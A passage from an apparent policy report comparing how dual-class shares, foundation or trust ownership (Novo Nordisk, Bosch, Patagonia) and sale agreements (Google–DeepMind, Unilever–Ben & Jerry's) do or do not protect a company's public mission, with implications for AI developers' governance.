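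In June 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter to SpaceX that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in the company even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026). The New York City Comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, criticised Palantir's "insider-controlled governance structure" in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*. The Comptroller argued that the founders' disproportionate votes place more responsibility on the company's independent directors. Those directors, however, need the founders' votes to keep their seats.

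Shareholders who cannot win a vote can usually sue or sell. Ann Lipton, a law professor interviewed in TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), argues that SpaceX has weakened both options. Delaware's courts used to watch controlled companies closely, so founders who wanted extra votes had to accept more oversight. SpaceX has instead incorporated in Texas. Particle News reports that SpaceX's bylaws require investors to arbitrate claims and bar them from bringing class actions, in which many small shareholders sue together. Shareholders also need at least $1 million of stock or a 3% stake to submit a proposal.

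Lipton's point about selling concerns index funds, which buy whatever is in a stock-market index. SpaceX successfully lobbied Nasdaq to loosen its rules on when a new company can join its index. A pension fund that tracks the index would have to own SpaceX shares regardless of what it thought of Musk's control. This weakens the argument that investors who dislike a share structure can stay away or pay less.

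Companies usually present unequal votes as a way for founders to pursue a long-term vision without activist investors forcing changes on them (Fortune, 2026). At an AI company, those changes could include reversing a costly safety decision. But this defense assumes that the founder's long-term vision includes the public purpose, and neither Palantir's nor SpaceX's share rules require it to.

### What the evidence on dual-class shares shows

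Companies now list with unequal voting rights much more often than they used to. Lichtenberg cites counts by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed on American stock markets had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all new American listings. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%.

Ritter also compared returns. Over their first three years on the market, dual-class technology companies that listed since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4. This is good evidence that investors who bought dual-class technology shares have not, on average, done badly. It is much weaker evidence that founder control caused the gains, for several reasons:

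- Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors compete to buy in. The companies might have done just as well with one vote per share.
- A few huge winners can produce a high average. If nine companies each trailed by 5 points and a tenth beat the market by 235, the average would still be 19 points ahead.
- Returns depend on the starting price. If investors expect founder control to cost a fifth of a company's value, they pay $80 for a share that would otherwise be worth $100. If they are right, the share then performs like any other, and the cost never appears in its returns.

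Three years is also too short to show what happens as founders age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared the market values, relative to assets, of American dual-class companies and similar single-class ones over the years after listing. The dual-class companies began with a higher valuation, but the advantage had disappeared roughly six to nine years after listing. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent dual-class structures traded at a significant discount to those with sunsets. Part of that gap could reflect other differences between the companies, such as the kind of founder who agrees to a sunset.

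Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known argument for sunsets in a 2017 article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They argue that even if a founder is the best person to run a company when it lists, this becomes less likely as markets change and the founder ages. Sumner Redstone, for example, still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, while people around him fought in court over whether he was mentally fit. The harm from founder control also tends to grow, because founders often sell shares and so bear less of it themselves.

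Founders also have little reason to give up control. Suppose a founder owns 7% of a company, and ending the special votes would add $10 billion to its value. The founder would gain $700 million and the other shareholders $9.3 billion. A founder who values control at more than $700 million will keep it. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that special votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. CII prefers seven years or less. In 2018 it asked the American exchanges to require this, without success.

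Palantir and Anthropic set no fixed date for their founders' votes to end. Those votes end with the founders' own agreements or departures, however badly the company has performed. A founder could fairly object that a fixed date would encourage an activist to wait, and that an AI developer's hardest decisions may come after year seven.

None of these studies measured whether a company kept its mission. A founder who dropped a costly safety commitment and made more money would raise the average return. Better evidence would come from a list of companies with a stated public purpose, showing who held the votes and which companies later weakened or dropped that purpose. xAI would be one example of a company that dropped its purpose, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

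A sunset might also do little for a mission, since it shifts voting power from founders to investors, who may care even less about the purpose. Its effect depends on who else has power when the founders' extra votes expire. At Anthropic, the trust would still elect most of the board if its own powers had survived. At SpaceX, if Class B lost its special rights, shareholders with one vote per share would elect every director.

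## Companies owned by foundations and trusts: Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Patagonia

A sunset clause deals with ageing founders by letting their extra votes expire. Some founders and their heirs have instead given the votes to a foundation or trust, which can outlast them. OpenAI's Foundation, which can appoint directors, is a recent American example. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and the German engineering group Bosch have had this structure for decades, and the American clothing company Patagonia adopted it in 2022.

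| Company | Holder | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation, through Novo Holdings | 28.1% | 77.3% |
| | All other investors | 71.9% | 22.7% |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity | 94% | None |
| | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a partnership | Almost none | About 93% |
| | Bosch family, directly | 0.001% | About 7% |
| | Bosch itself and a family company | About 6% | Little or none |
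| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | 100% |
| | Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit | 98% | None |

### Novo Nordisk's A shares

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Investors can buy its B shares in Copenhagen or, as certificates, in New York. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares, which are unlisted, through its wholly owned investment company, Novo Holdings. Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025) lists about 1.07 billion A shares with 100 votes each and 3.39 billion B shares with ten each. The A shares make up 24% of the capital but carry 76% of the votes. The Foundation also has some B shares, which bring its share of the votes to the 77.3% that Novo Holdings reports.

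These votes are fixed, unlike those of Anthropic's Class F, so new B shares dilute them. But even if the Foundation bought none of the new stock, Novo Nordisk could issue about 7.7 billion more B shares, well over its present total of 4.5 billion shares, before the Foundation lost its voting majority. The Foundation would then own only about a tenth of the capital.

The Foundation's directors decide how to use the votes. Under the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association*, six to twelve directors serve one-year terms and must leave by the age of 75. They elect new directors by a two-thirds majority, and Novo Nordisk's shareholders have no say in the choice. Employees of the group elect additional directors where Danish law requires it, but these directors take no part in nominating the others.

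Novo Nordisk has its own board. Shareholders elect the chair, the vice chair and two to eight other directors each year by simple majority, so the Foundation can fill all these seats. Danish law also lets employees elect half as many directors as the shareholders do. According to Novo Nordisk, the board in 2026 has eight directors elected by shareholders and four elected by employees for four-year terms. The Foundation's votes cannot remove the employee-elected directors.

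### What it takes to end the Foundation's control

The Foundation's articles, which serve as its charter, forbid it to part with Novo Holdings for as long as the Foundation exists. They also require its directors to prevent Novo Holdings from selling the A shares. Novo Nordisk therefore states that nobody can revoke the difference in votes between A and B shares.

The Foundation may give up its controlling interest only as part of a capital increase or merger, and only if its directors think this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the directors must agree, and the Danish foundation authority must consent.

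The articles can also change. Altering the Foundation's purposes or dissolving it requires a unanimous board vote, and any other amendment requires two-thirds. The ban on selling A shares is not among the purposes, so eight of twelve directors could vote to delete it. The law also requires official consent for any of these changes.

The articles also require the Foundation's directors to vote against any proposal to narrow Novo Nordisk's stated business unless two-thirds of them and the Danish authorities have approved it. Anthropic's Class F rules place no comparable requirement on the founders.

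Outside investors' one real veto is over changes to the company's own articles. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, these normally need two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. The Foundation easily meets the first requirement alone, but its 28% of the capital is too little to meet the second at a well-attended meeting. If every share took part, outsiders could block a change with a third of the capital, slightly under half of the shares they own. If holders of fewer than about a fifth of the outside shares took part, the Foundation's stake would be at least two-thirds of the capital present.

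Requiring amendments to win a set share of the capital as well as the votes would greatly limit the founders of a founder-controlled AI company. Anthropic's founders own about an eighth of its stock, so they would need the support of many other investors to pass any amendment. The rule protects investors better than it protects a purpose, though, because it gives the extra veto to investors who may care mainly about returns.

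### The Foundation replaces the board in 2025

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and briefly became Europe's most valuable company. Then supply problems, cheap copies of its drugs and competition from the American firm Eli Lilly cut into its growth. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. On the same day Lars Rebien Sørensen joined the board as an observer. He had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation since 2018. According to the Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, the plan then was for him to stand as an ordinary director in March 2026.

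Jørgensen's successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and planned to cut 11% of jobs. The Foundation supported him, and Sørensen later said that the two boards had not disagreed over strategy since the appointment. Their dispute was over who should sit on the company's board. The existing board, chaired by Helge Lund, wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of its members. The Foundation wanted to change more of the board sooner.

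The disagreement became public on October 21, when Novo Nordisk (2025) announced an extraordinary shareholder meeting for November 14. Lund said the board had called it after considering that the Foundation controlled most of the votes. Neither he nor the vice chair would stand again, and nor would five independent directors. Of the eight directors elected by shareholders, only Kasim Kutay, who ran Novo Holdings, stayed, along with the four employee directors.

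Sørensen blamed the old board for reacting too slowly to changes in the American market. "This is a huge failure," he said (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). He was more conciliatory with analysts. One of them called the Foundation's move "a bit of a coup", according to BioSpace. He rejected the word and said the Foundation had not wanted the whole board to resign and did not want to govern this way in future.

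Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reasonably argued that Novo Nordisk's market was moving too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March, and proposed that Sørensen chair the company for only two to three years while he looked for a successor. But he would also remain chair of the Foundation. The group's governance principles called for an independent chair at Novo Nordisk and allowed people to sit only on adjacent boards in the chain of ownership. In *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions*, the directors set both rules aside because they thought experience mattered more for now than keeping the companies at arm's length.

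The board that wrote those principles could therefore suspend them when they became inconvenient, but it could not have suspended the rule on A shares, which is in the articles.

Investors without control could do little in response except vote. According to Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025), Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained on all five proposals, and the California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the changes.

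The Norwegian fund gave no reason for abstaining at the time. The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025) puts its stake at 1.79%, worth $5.54 billion in June. The stake was all B shares, so the fund had about 0.6% of the votes. The Foundation would still have won by more than three to one if every outside investor had voted against it.

On November 14 shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong, Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels to the board. The former Pfizer scientist Mikael Dolsten had withdrawn his candidacy, and the Foundation chose not to replace him before the meeting. Lund told shareholders that the two sides had failed to agree on "governance principles" as well as the board's membership, according to Gronholt-Pedersen (2025).

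Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were now independent. The company added three independent directors at its annual meeting in March 2026, bringing the total to five of eight. The Norwegian fund still abstained on Sørensen's re-election. This time it gave a reason, citing concerns about shareholder protection, as Chopping (2026) reports in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*.

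It's hard to say whether the intervention was good for the company, because the share price had already more than halved in the year before it and investors disagreed about the cause. The intervention does show that a foundation with a secure majority will use its power, at least when money is at stake. The old directors agreed to leave as soon as they knew what the Foundation wanted, and the vote three weeks later only confirmed the change.

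The episode is weaker evidence of how the Foundation would protect a social mission. The Foundation's first stated purpose is to give Novo Nordisk and its other companies a stable basis for their business, and grants for research and humanitarian causes come after that. Sørensen was therefore acting roughly in line with the articles when he responded to falling sales. Nobody had accused the old board of neglecting patients or science, so the episode did not test whether the Foundation would remove directors for being too commercial.

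### Who supervises a Danish foundation

A foundation has no owners who could replace bad directors, so Denmark gives part of that job to the state. Under the act on commercial foundations, published in the state's legal database Retsinformation, a foundation counts as commercial if it trades or controls a company, unless the business is only a small part of its affairs. The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board Competency Profile*, it checks that they follow the law and their own articles.

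The authority can act without a complaint from an owner. In July 2016, a lawyer wrote to it about several transactions by a foundation's directors on behalf of the founder's heirs, who owned no part of the foundation. The authority compared the foundation's grants, loans and pay with its articles, asked the directors to explain themselves, and in 2017 issued a decision on unlawful payments and the removal of directors (Erhvervsstyrelsen, 2017). At Anthropic, by contrast, the lawyers who designed the trust named only the company and certain long-standing shareholders as able to enforce the trust's purpose.

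The authority also looks at who sits on the boards. In *Uafhængighed i Fond 1 og Fond 2*, Erhvervsstyrelsen (2021) found that two foundations lacked the independence the law requires, because all the directors of both also formed the board of the only body that received their grants. The ruling concerned grants, not a subsidiary, so it would not automatically apply to a case like Sørensen's, where one person chairs both the foundation and the company it controls. But it shows that a Danish regulator can object to an overlap before anyone has misused it.

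Foundations sometimes ask for permission in advance. In June 2024 the Danish government invited the Novo Nordisk Foundation to join a project to halt the loss of nature and wildlife in Denmark. The Foundation's law firm, Plesner, then asked the Danish Business Authority to confirm that the Foundation could take part, or else to consent (*Anmodning om Erhvervsstyrelsens bekræftelse eller samtykke til ekstraordinær disposition*, 2024). Asking first is a careful way to handle spending outside a foundation's usual work. It is also slightly uncomfortable, since one part of the government was deciding whether the Foundation could give money that another part had requested.

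Every commercial foundation must also state whether it follows a national set of recommendations on good governance, but it may depart from them if it explains why. The authority may question a poor explanation and can sometimes order a change, according to HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*.

A foundation's directors have needed consent from both the Business Authority and the Department of Civil Affairs to amend the articles or liquidate the foundation. A 2025 draft law would remove the Department's role, leaving the Business Authority as the only regulator that must consent. Deloitte's *Høringsudkast til ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* describes several such changes as intended to shift responsibility towards foundations' own boards. The draft would tighten other rules, including those on agreements between a foundation and its directors.

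Foundation regulators are good at catching directors who pay themselves too much or ignore the articles, but much worse at catching poor judgement. They would not have stopped the Novo Nordisk Foundation from replacing the company's board, because the Foundation was using its votes as the articles allow. An AI company's mission would raise the same difficulty, because whether a model is safe enough to release is mostly a matter of judgement, and foundation regulators have no expertise in judging model safety.

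### Bosch: a charity without votes

Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns 94% of Bosch's capital but has no votes. Most of the votes belong, Bosch says, to Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a partnership whose task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence. The charity's shares carried votes until it passed them to the partnership. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution*, capital and votes are separate because a charitable institution should not engage in corporate activity, and because the separation lets it do charitable work without having to question how the company does business.

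In December 2020 the Bosch family gave away nearly all of its remaining stake of about 7.4%, most of it to a new nonprofit company, ERBO II, and the rest to a foundation that Robert Bosch Stiftung runs. The family kept 0.001% of the shares, which carry about 7% of the votes (Robert Bosch Stiftung, *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH*, 2020). The partnership can therefore hold at most about 93% of the votes.

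The partnership is difficult for anyone else to stop. German law requires three-quarters of the votes cast to amend the articles of a limited company like Bosch, and the partnership has that many on its own. German law also gives employees of a company this large half of the seats on the supervisory board. But the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides disagree, and the chair has a second vote to break ties.

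The rules for replacing partners are in the partnership's contract. Unless a partnership's contract sets different rules, German law requires all partners to agree before a new one can join or the contract can change. Former managers have been prominent among the partners. Franz Fehrenbach, once Bosch's chief executive, and Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, once its deputy chief executive, each later became a managing partner and chair of the supervisory board. People who know the company well supervise it, but they may be slow to question decisions they helped make.

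Bosch's charity, Robert Bosch Stiftung, would be in a weak position if it thought the company was harming the public, because it receives a share of the dividends but cannot elect anyone. Despite its name, it is legally a limited company and not a foundation, so Germany's foundation supervisors do not oversee it. The structure protects the company from takeovers and from the charity's need for income, and its purpose is long-term independence, which is a business purpose. Another company could use the structure for a public mission only if the contract of the partnership that holds the votes included that mission and someone outside could enforce it.

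### Patagonia: a private trust with all the votes

Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the whole company in September 2022. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, 2% of the total, and the Holdfast Collective received the non-voting 98%. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* describes the trust's aim as making the company's purpose and values more permanent, so that nobody departs from the founder's intent.

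According to Fortune (2022), members of the family and their closest advisers oversee the trust, which approves the company's directors and any change to its charter. Holdfast has no part in these decisions. It receives the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest and spends them on environmental causes. It can also campaign for political candidates because it is a type of American nonprofit with more political freedom than an ordinary charity. The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy* cites estimates of about $3 billion for the company's value and $100 million for its yearly profit. If Patagonia paid out all of that profit, Holdfast would receive $98 million and the trust $2 million.

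The people with the votes therefore have little to gain from a higher profit, and Holdfast, the nonprofit that would gain, can't vote for one. This separates voting power from profit more cleanly than at OpenAI, where the Foundation both appoints the directors and owns about a quarter of the stock. Holdfast might still get a class vote on an amendment that harmed its shares, since many American states give non-voting shares that protection.

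The arrangement can change much more easily than Novo Nordisk's. The trust has every ordinary vote, so no other shareholder has to agree to a new charter or a new purpose. Whoever controls the trust could also sell the voting stock, unless the trust deed forbids it. The limits are in the deed, which is normally private.

American law adds few safeguards to those in a purpose trust's deed. Most states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that lets a person named in the deed enforce the trust, or a court appoint someone if the deed names nobody. Delaware has its own rules, which Anthropic's trust relies on. No American agency routinely checks a trust's accounts against its purpose, as the Danish authority does, and a deed can let the trustees amend it without any official's approval. Much depends on whom the founder chose as enforcer, because a friend or adviser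 of the founder's family may not want to sue them.

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Patagonia Purpose Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it | The Danish Business Authority | Family members and advisers |
| Who can complain to a regulator | Anyone, including people with no stake | No equivalent regulator |
| Who must agree to new terms | The directors, by two-thirds or unanimously, and the state | Whoever the deed names |
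| Can it sell the votes? | No, apart from an exception that needs official consent | Depends on the deed |

The looser form lets a family commit a company to fighting climate change in its own words and adjust the details when the science changes, without persuading an official who doesn't know the business. It can also work in a country whose government might be hostile to the cause. These advantages are greatest while the founder's circle still runs the trust. Kenan Institute's *Is Patagonia's Yvon Chouinard a Stakeholder Capitalist or an Altruist?* notes that the trust must also see that Patagonia remains a socially and environmentally responsible business, which leaves a lot to the overseers' interpretation. The main test of this arrangement will come when people who never worked with Chouinard take over.

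### How foundation-owned companies perform

*Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) explains why economists long expected foundation ownership to work badly. Foundation directors do not personally profit when the company does well, so they have less reason to watch its managers closely. The company may also grow more slowly, because the foundation would lose control if the company sold many new shares. However, an owner that never needs to sell can wait longer for research and large investments to pay off.

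The Danish economist Steen Thomsen has led much of the work that tests these predictions. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, used Danish data and found that foundations keep their companies for longer than other owners do, and that these companies replace managers less often and borrow less. Researchers in the same programme also found that foundation-owned companies survive longer. Thomsen claimed that they last five times as long as others, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*.

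Thomsen presented a study of 318 listed companies from 2000 to 2020, with more than 3,000 yearly observations. He compared foundation-owned firms with family-owned and investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industries. Each foundation-owned firm's controlling owner was a foundation with a stake of more than 20%. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, an account of his talk at a Thai business school, reports that the foundation-owned firms were more profitable. Earlier studies, some of which also looked at growth, market value and share returns, had mostly found such firms no worse than others or slightly better.

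These results are good evidence against the prediction that foundation ownership ruins companies. They are weaker evidence that it improves them, because founders do not choose at random which companies to give away. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year and 600 fail within 20 years. Founders who retire after 20 years can donate only the surviving 400. If researchers measured each company's lifespan from its first day, the donated companies would seem remarkably long-lived even if the foundations had done nothing for them.

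Comparing firms of the same size and industry removes only part of this problem. A founder who expects the company to need a lot of outside money will probably not give it to a foundation that must keep control, so foundations are likely to receive companies that can already pay for their own growth. Those companies would be profitable and have little debt under any owner. Firms also entered and left Thomsen's sample, which has fewer than the 6,600 or more observations that 318 firms would give over 21 years. If weaker foundation-owned firms were more likely to leave, for example because the foundation sold its stake, the remaining firms would look better than the group as a whole.

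Some of the findings also follow from the legal rules. The Novo Nordisk Foundation may not sell its A shares, so its ownership is stable whether or not that benefits anyone. Less frequent changes of management can reflect patience or too little pressure on managers. In 2025 the Foundation concluded that Novo Nordisk's directors had been too patient.

*Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added a missing acknowledgement to the 2018 study that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project. This does not make the findings wrong, and the Danish data would be hard to study without the foundations' cooperation, but readers should know that the owners under study helped pay for the research.

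Evidence on how these companies treat employees is more relevant to the question of mission. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the research, reports that foundation-owned companies tend to pay their employees well and dismiss them less often, but warns that the model needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". This suggests that foundation owners leave some room for aims besides profit. However, the finding is only an average, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation backed a chief executive who was cutting one job in nine.

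The largest gap is that most of these foundations want their companies to prosper, and many state that aim in their articles, so a company's profitability shows that its foundation achieved one of its purposes. An AI company's foundation or trust may have to make its company earn less, by delaying a model or refusing a customer, and the Danish samples do not isolate that choice. A more useful study would count how often foundations voted for their charitable purpose when it conflicted with the company's profits.

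## Promises written into a sale: DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

The Novo Nordisk Foundation and Patagonia's trust each protect a company's mission by holding the votes. Some founders have instead sold the whole company and relied on the buyer's promises. Google bought the AI developer DeepMind in 2014, and the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Each buyer ended up with every share, so only a contract protected the mission.

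### What Google promised DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google later bought the company for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Hassabis later said in interviews that the terms of the sale included an ethics board and a ban on using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

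Google has never published the agreement. In 2019 *1843*, a magazine from the publisher of The Economist, reported that the two sides had also signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which would give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. That would have been an unusual concession for a buyer. Outsiders cannot check whether the agreement had an end date or who could sue if Google ignored it.

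Google did not name the members of DeepMind's ethics board. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a meeting at SpaceX that included Musk, Hassabis and Google co-founder Larry Page. According to a former aide, Musk thought the board was worthless, and by the end of 2015 he had helped found OpenAI, a rival. People who know enough about AI to sit on such a board often have competing plans.

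The evidence for the main points in DeepMind's story varies a lot in quality.

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's stated mission, and its research work for other Google companies | Its filed accounts |
| The ethics board and the military ban as terms of the sale | Hassabis's public statements; the text is private |
| The ethics board's control over AGI | One magazine report |
| The founders' plan for a separate legal structure, and Google's refusal | Press reports and books that rely on people familiar with the talks |
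| The merger of DeepMind with Google's other main AI lab in 2023 | Google's own announcement |

### DeepMind's bid for independence

After the sale, the founders spent years trying to get a stronger arrangement. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's report, describes in her 2024 book *Supremacy* a proposed "global interest company" with independent trustees, which Google would have continued to fund.

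Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had wanted people who did not work for Google to oversee the company.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with after the sale because Google held all the votes. Section 168 of the UK's Companies Act lets a simple majority of shareholders' votes remove a director, whatever any agreement with that director provides. Three-quarters of the votes can rewrite a company's articles, the British equivalent of a charter. English law lets a company give some shares extra votes on the removal of a director, as the House of Lords accepted in *Bushell v Faith* (1970), but the founders had no shares left.

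DeepMind also needed Google's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and according to its accounts for that year, the group wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. In 2021 DeepMind (2022) still described its mission as solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity", but its work included research services for other companies in the group. The founders could have threatened to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they would have left the technology behind.

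Google had good reasons to refuse. The directors of its parent company, Alphabet, owe duties to shareholders and would have found it hard to justify paying for years of research that other people would control. Independent trustees could also have made bad decisions that nobody could reverse. The duty to shareholders is only part of the explanation, though, because Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so outside investors could not have outvoted them if they had wanted to let DeepMind go.

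In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merged lab builds Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products, so a separation would now be far more expensive than the one Google turned down.

The military ban also seems to have weakened. In 2024 TIME reported that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. Hassabis co-wrote an accompanying post arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change broke a term of the 2014 sale. Even if it did, the founders who sold the company probably had the best claim to sue, and one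 of them, Hassabis, had publicly defended the change.

The sale did give DeepMind considerable freedom for years. Hassabis made $136 million, kept the headquarters in London and could pursue more or less whatever he liked, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about him. With Google's funding, the lab built AlphaGo, which beat a champion Go player in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. But this freedom depended on Google's goodwill, and it shrank once AI became central to Google's business.

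### The Ben & Jerry's agreement of 2000

The terms of the Ben & Jerry's sale are public. Unilever paid $43.60 a share, which valued the company at $326 million, according to Just Food. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped Unilever would expand the company's social role (Food Online, 2000).

The formal buyer was Conopco, Unilever's American subsidiary. Cohen later filed the full contract in court as an exhibit to his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022). The contract sets up a board of 11 directors with one-year terms.

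| Directors | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, the independent directors | 7 | The Class I directors already in office |
| Class M | 2 | Meadowbrook Lane, an investment firm, at first; then the Class M directors in office |
| Class U | 1 | Conopco |
| Chief executive | 1 | Conopco, after consulting a committee that originally consisted of Cohen and Greenfield |

The Class I directors therefore had a majority by themselves and chose their own successors, much as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do. Conopco promised to elect whomever each class nominated. It also promised to remove a director only if a majority of that director's class asked it to, except for the Class U director and a chief executive who had left the job.

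The board has "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. To protect the brand, a majority of directors can stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark, if their objection is reasonable. Conopco has the final say on the annual business plan and on who is chief executive. It also has primary responsibility for finance, operations and anything else the agreement does not give to the board.

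These areas overlap. If an ice-cream tub carries a statement about a war, the statement could be part of the social mission, but it is also marketing and can affect sales. The drafters dealt with this mostly by asking both sides to consult in good faith.

Some other promises are more precise. The company had to try to improve its social performance, on measures agreed with Conopco, faster than it increased its sales. It also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for prices and for the volume of ice cream sold. If both had doubled since 1999, the payment would be $4.4 million. After ten years, Unilever could stop the payments if it reasonably found the work of the company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, unacceptable.

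Almost none of this was in the new charter. The version attached to the agreement includes a mission statement, but it creates only one class of ordinary shares and does not mention independent directors. The parties promised to amend the charter and bylaws as needed to carry out the agreement. Even so, Conopco was the only shareholder, so the independent directors held their seats because Conopco had promised to vote for them.

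### Who can sue over it

In 2000 a company spokesperson said that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement, Food Online reported. The agreement's text is much narrower. It bars outsiders from enforcing the agreement, with listed exceptions.

| Promise | Who can enforce it besides the companies that signed |
|---|---|
| Election and removal of directors | Anyone on the board just before the alleged breach; for elections, also a rejected nominee |
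| A one-off gift of at least $5 million to the Foundation | The Foundation |
| Staff benefits and bonus, no large job cuts for two years, operations in Vermont for five, a "liveable wage", a $5 million fund for social ventures | Directors Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting jointly, with Conopco paying reasonable legal costs |
| The board's authority over the mission and the brand | Nobody |
| Yearly payments to charity | Nobody |

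For the terms that mattered most to the mission, then, the only company with a reason to sue Conopco was Ben & Jerry's, which Conopco owned. Enforcement worked as long as the independent directors ran the Ben & Jerry's board and could decide to sue in its name.

The amendment rules have a similar weakness. The signatories can change the agreement in writing, but anyone entitled to enforce a term must also sign a change to it. Ben & Jerry's could agree to a change only with the support of its board and of a majority of the remaining directors who had been in office in April 2000, a protection that weakened each time one of those directors retired. Changes to the terms on the mission and the brand don't need an outside enforcer's signature, so if the owner ever controlled the board, it could try to rewrite those terms by agreeing with its own subsidiary. A court might refuse to allow that,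 particularly if the owner had gained control by breaking the agreement.

### The disputes with Unilever, 2021 to 2025

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever added that the brand would stay on sale in Israel under a new arrangement. Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, objected that the board had not approved that part. Several American states then sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever or restricted new purchases.

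In June 2022, Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, the local manufacturer, who would go on selling there and in the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever within a week. Under their agreement, both sides had accepted that any breach would cause "irreparable damage" and justify a court order. A federal judge in New York nonetheless refused to block the sale in August, finding that Ben & Jerry's had not shown irreparable harm. The parties settled in December on confidential terms.

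In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging that Unilever had silenced its attempts to speak out about Gaza. Fortune (2024) reports that Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had said his company took no stance on such matters, but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views". According to the lawsuit, Unilever was not neutral, since it had donated to Israeli organisations and taken a position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

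In March 2025 the plaintiffs also alleged that Unilever was replacing the chief executive, David Stever, because of the brand's activism. Unilever had a strong position on this point, because the agreement lets the owner choose the chief executive and requires only that it consult in good faith. Greenfield resigned from the company that September.

### Magnum and the end of the independent board

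Unilever separated its ice-cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Ben & Jerry's became part of the new company, and its independent directors had no vote on the change of owner.

The board changed almost immediately. A new nine-year limit on service, which counted years already served, ended the terms of three directors, including Mittal, who had joined in 2008. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026, and that the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever.

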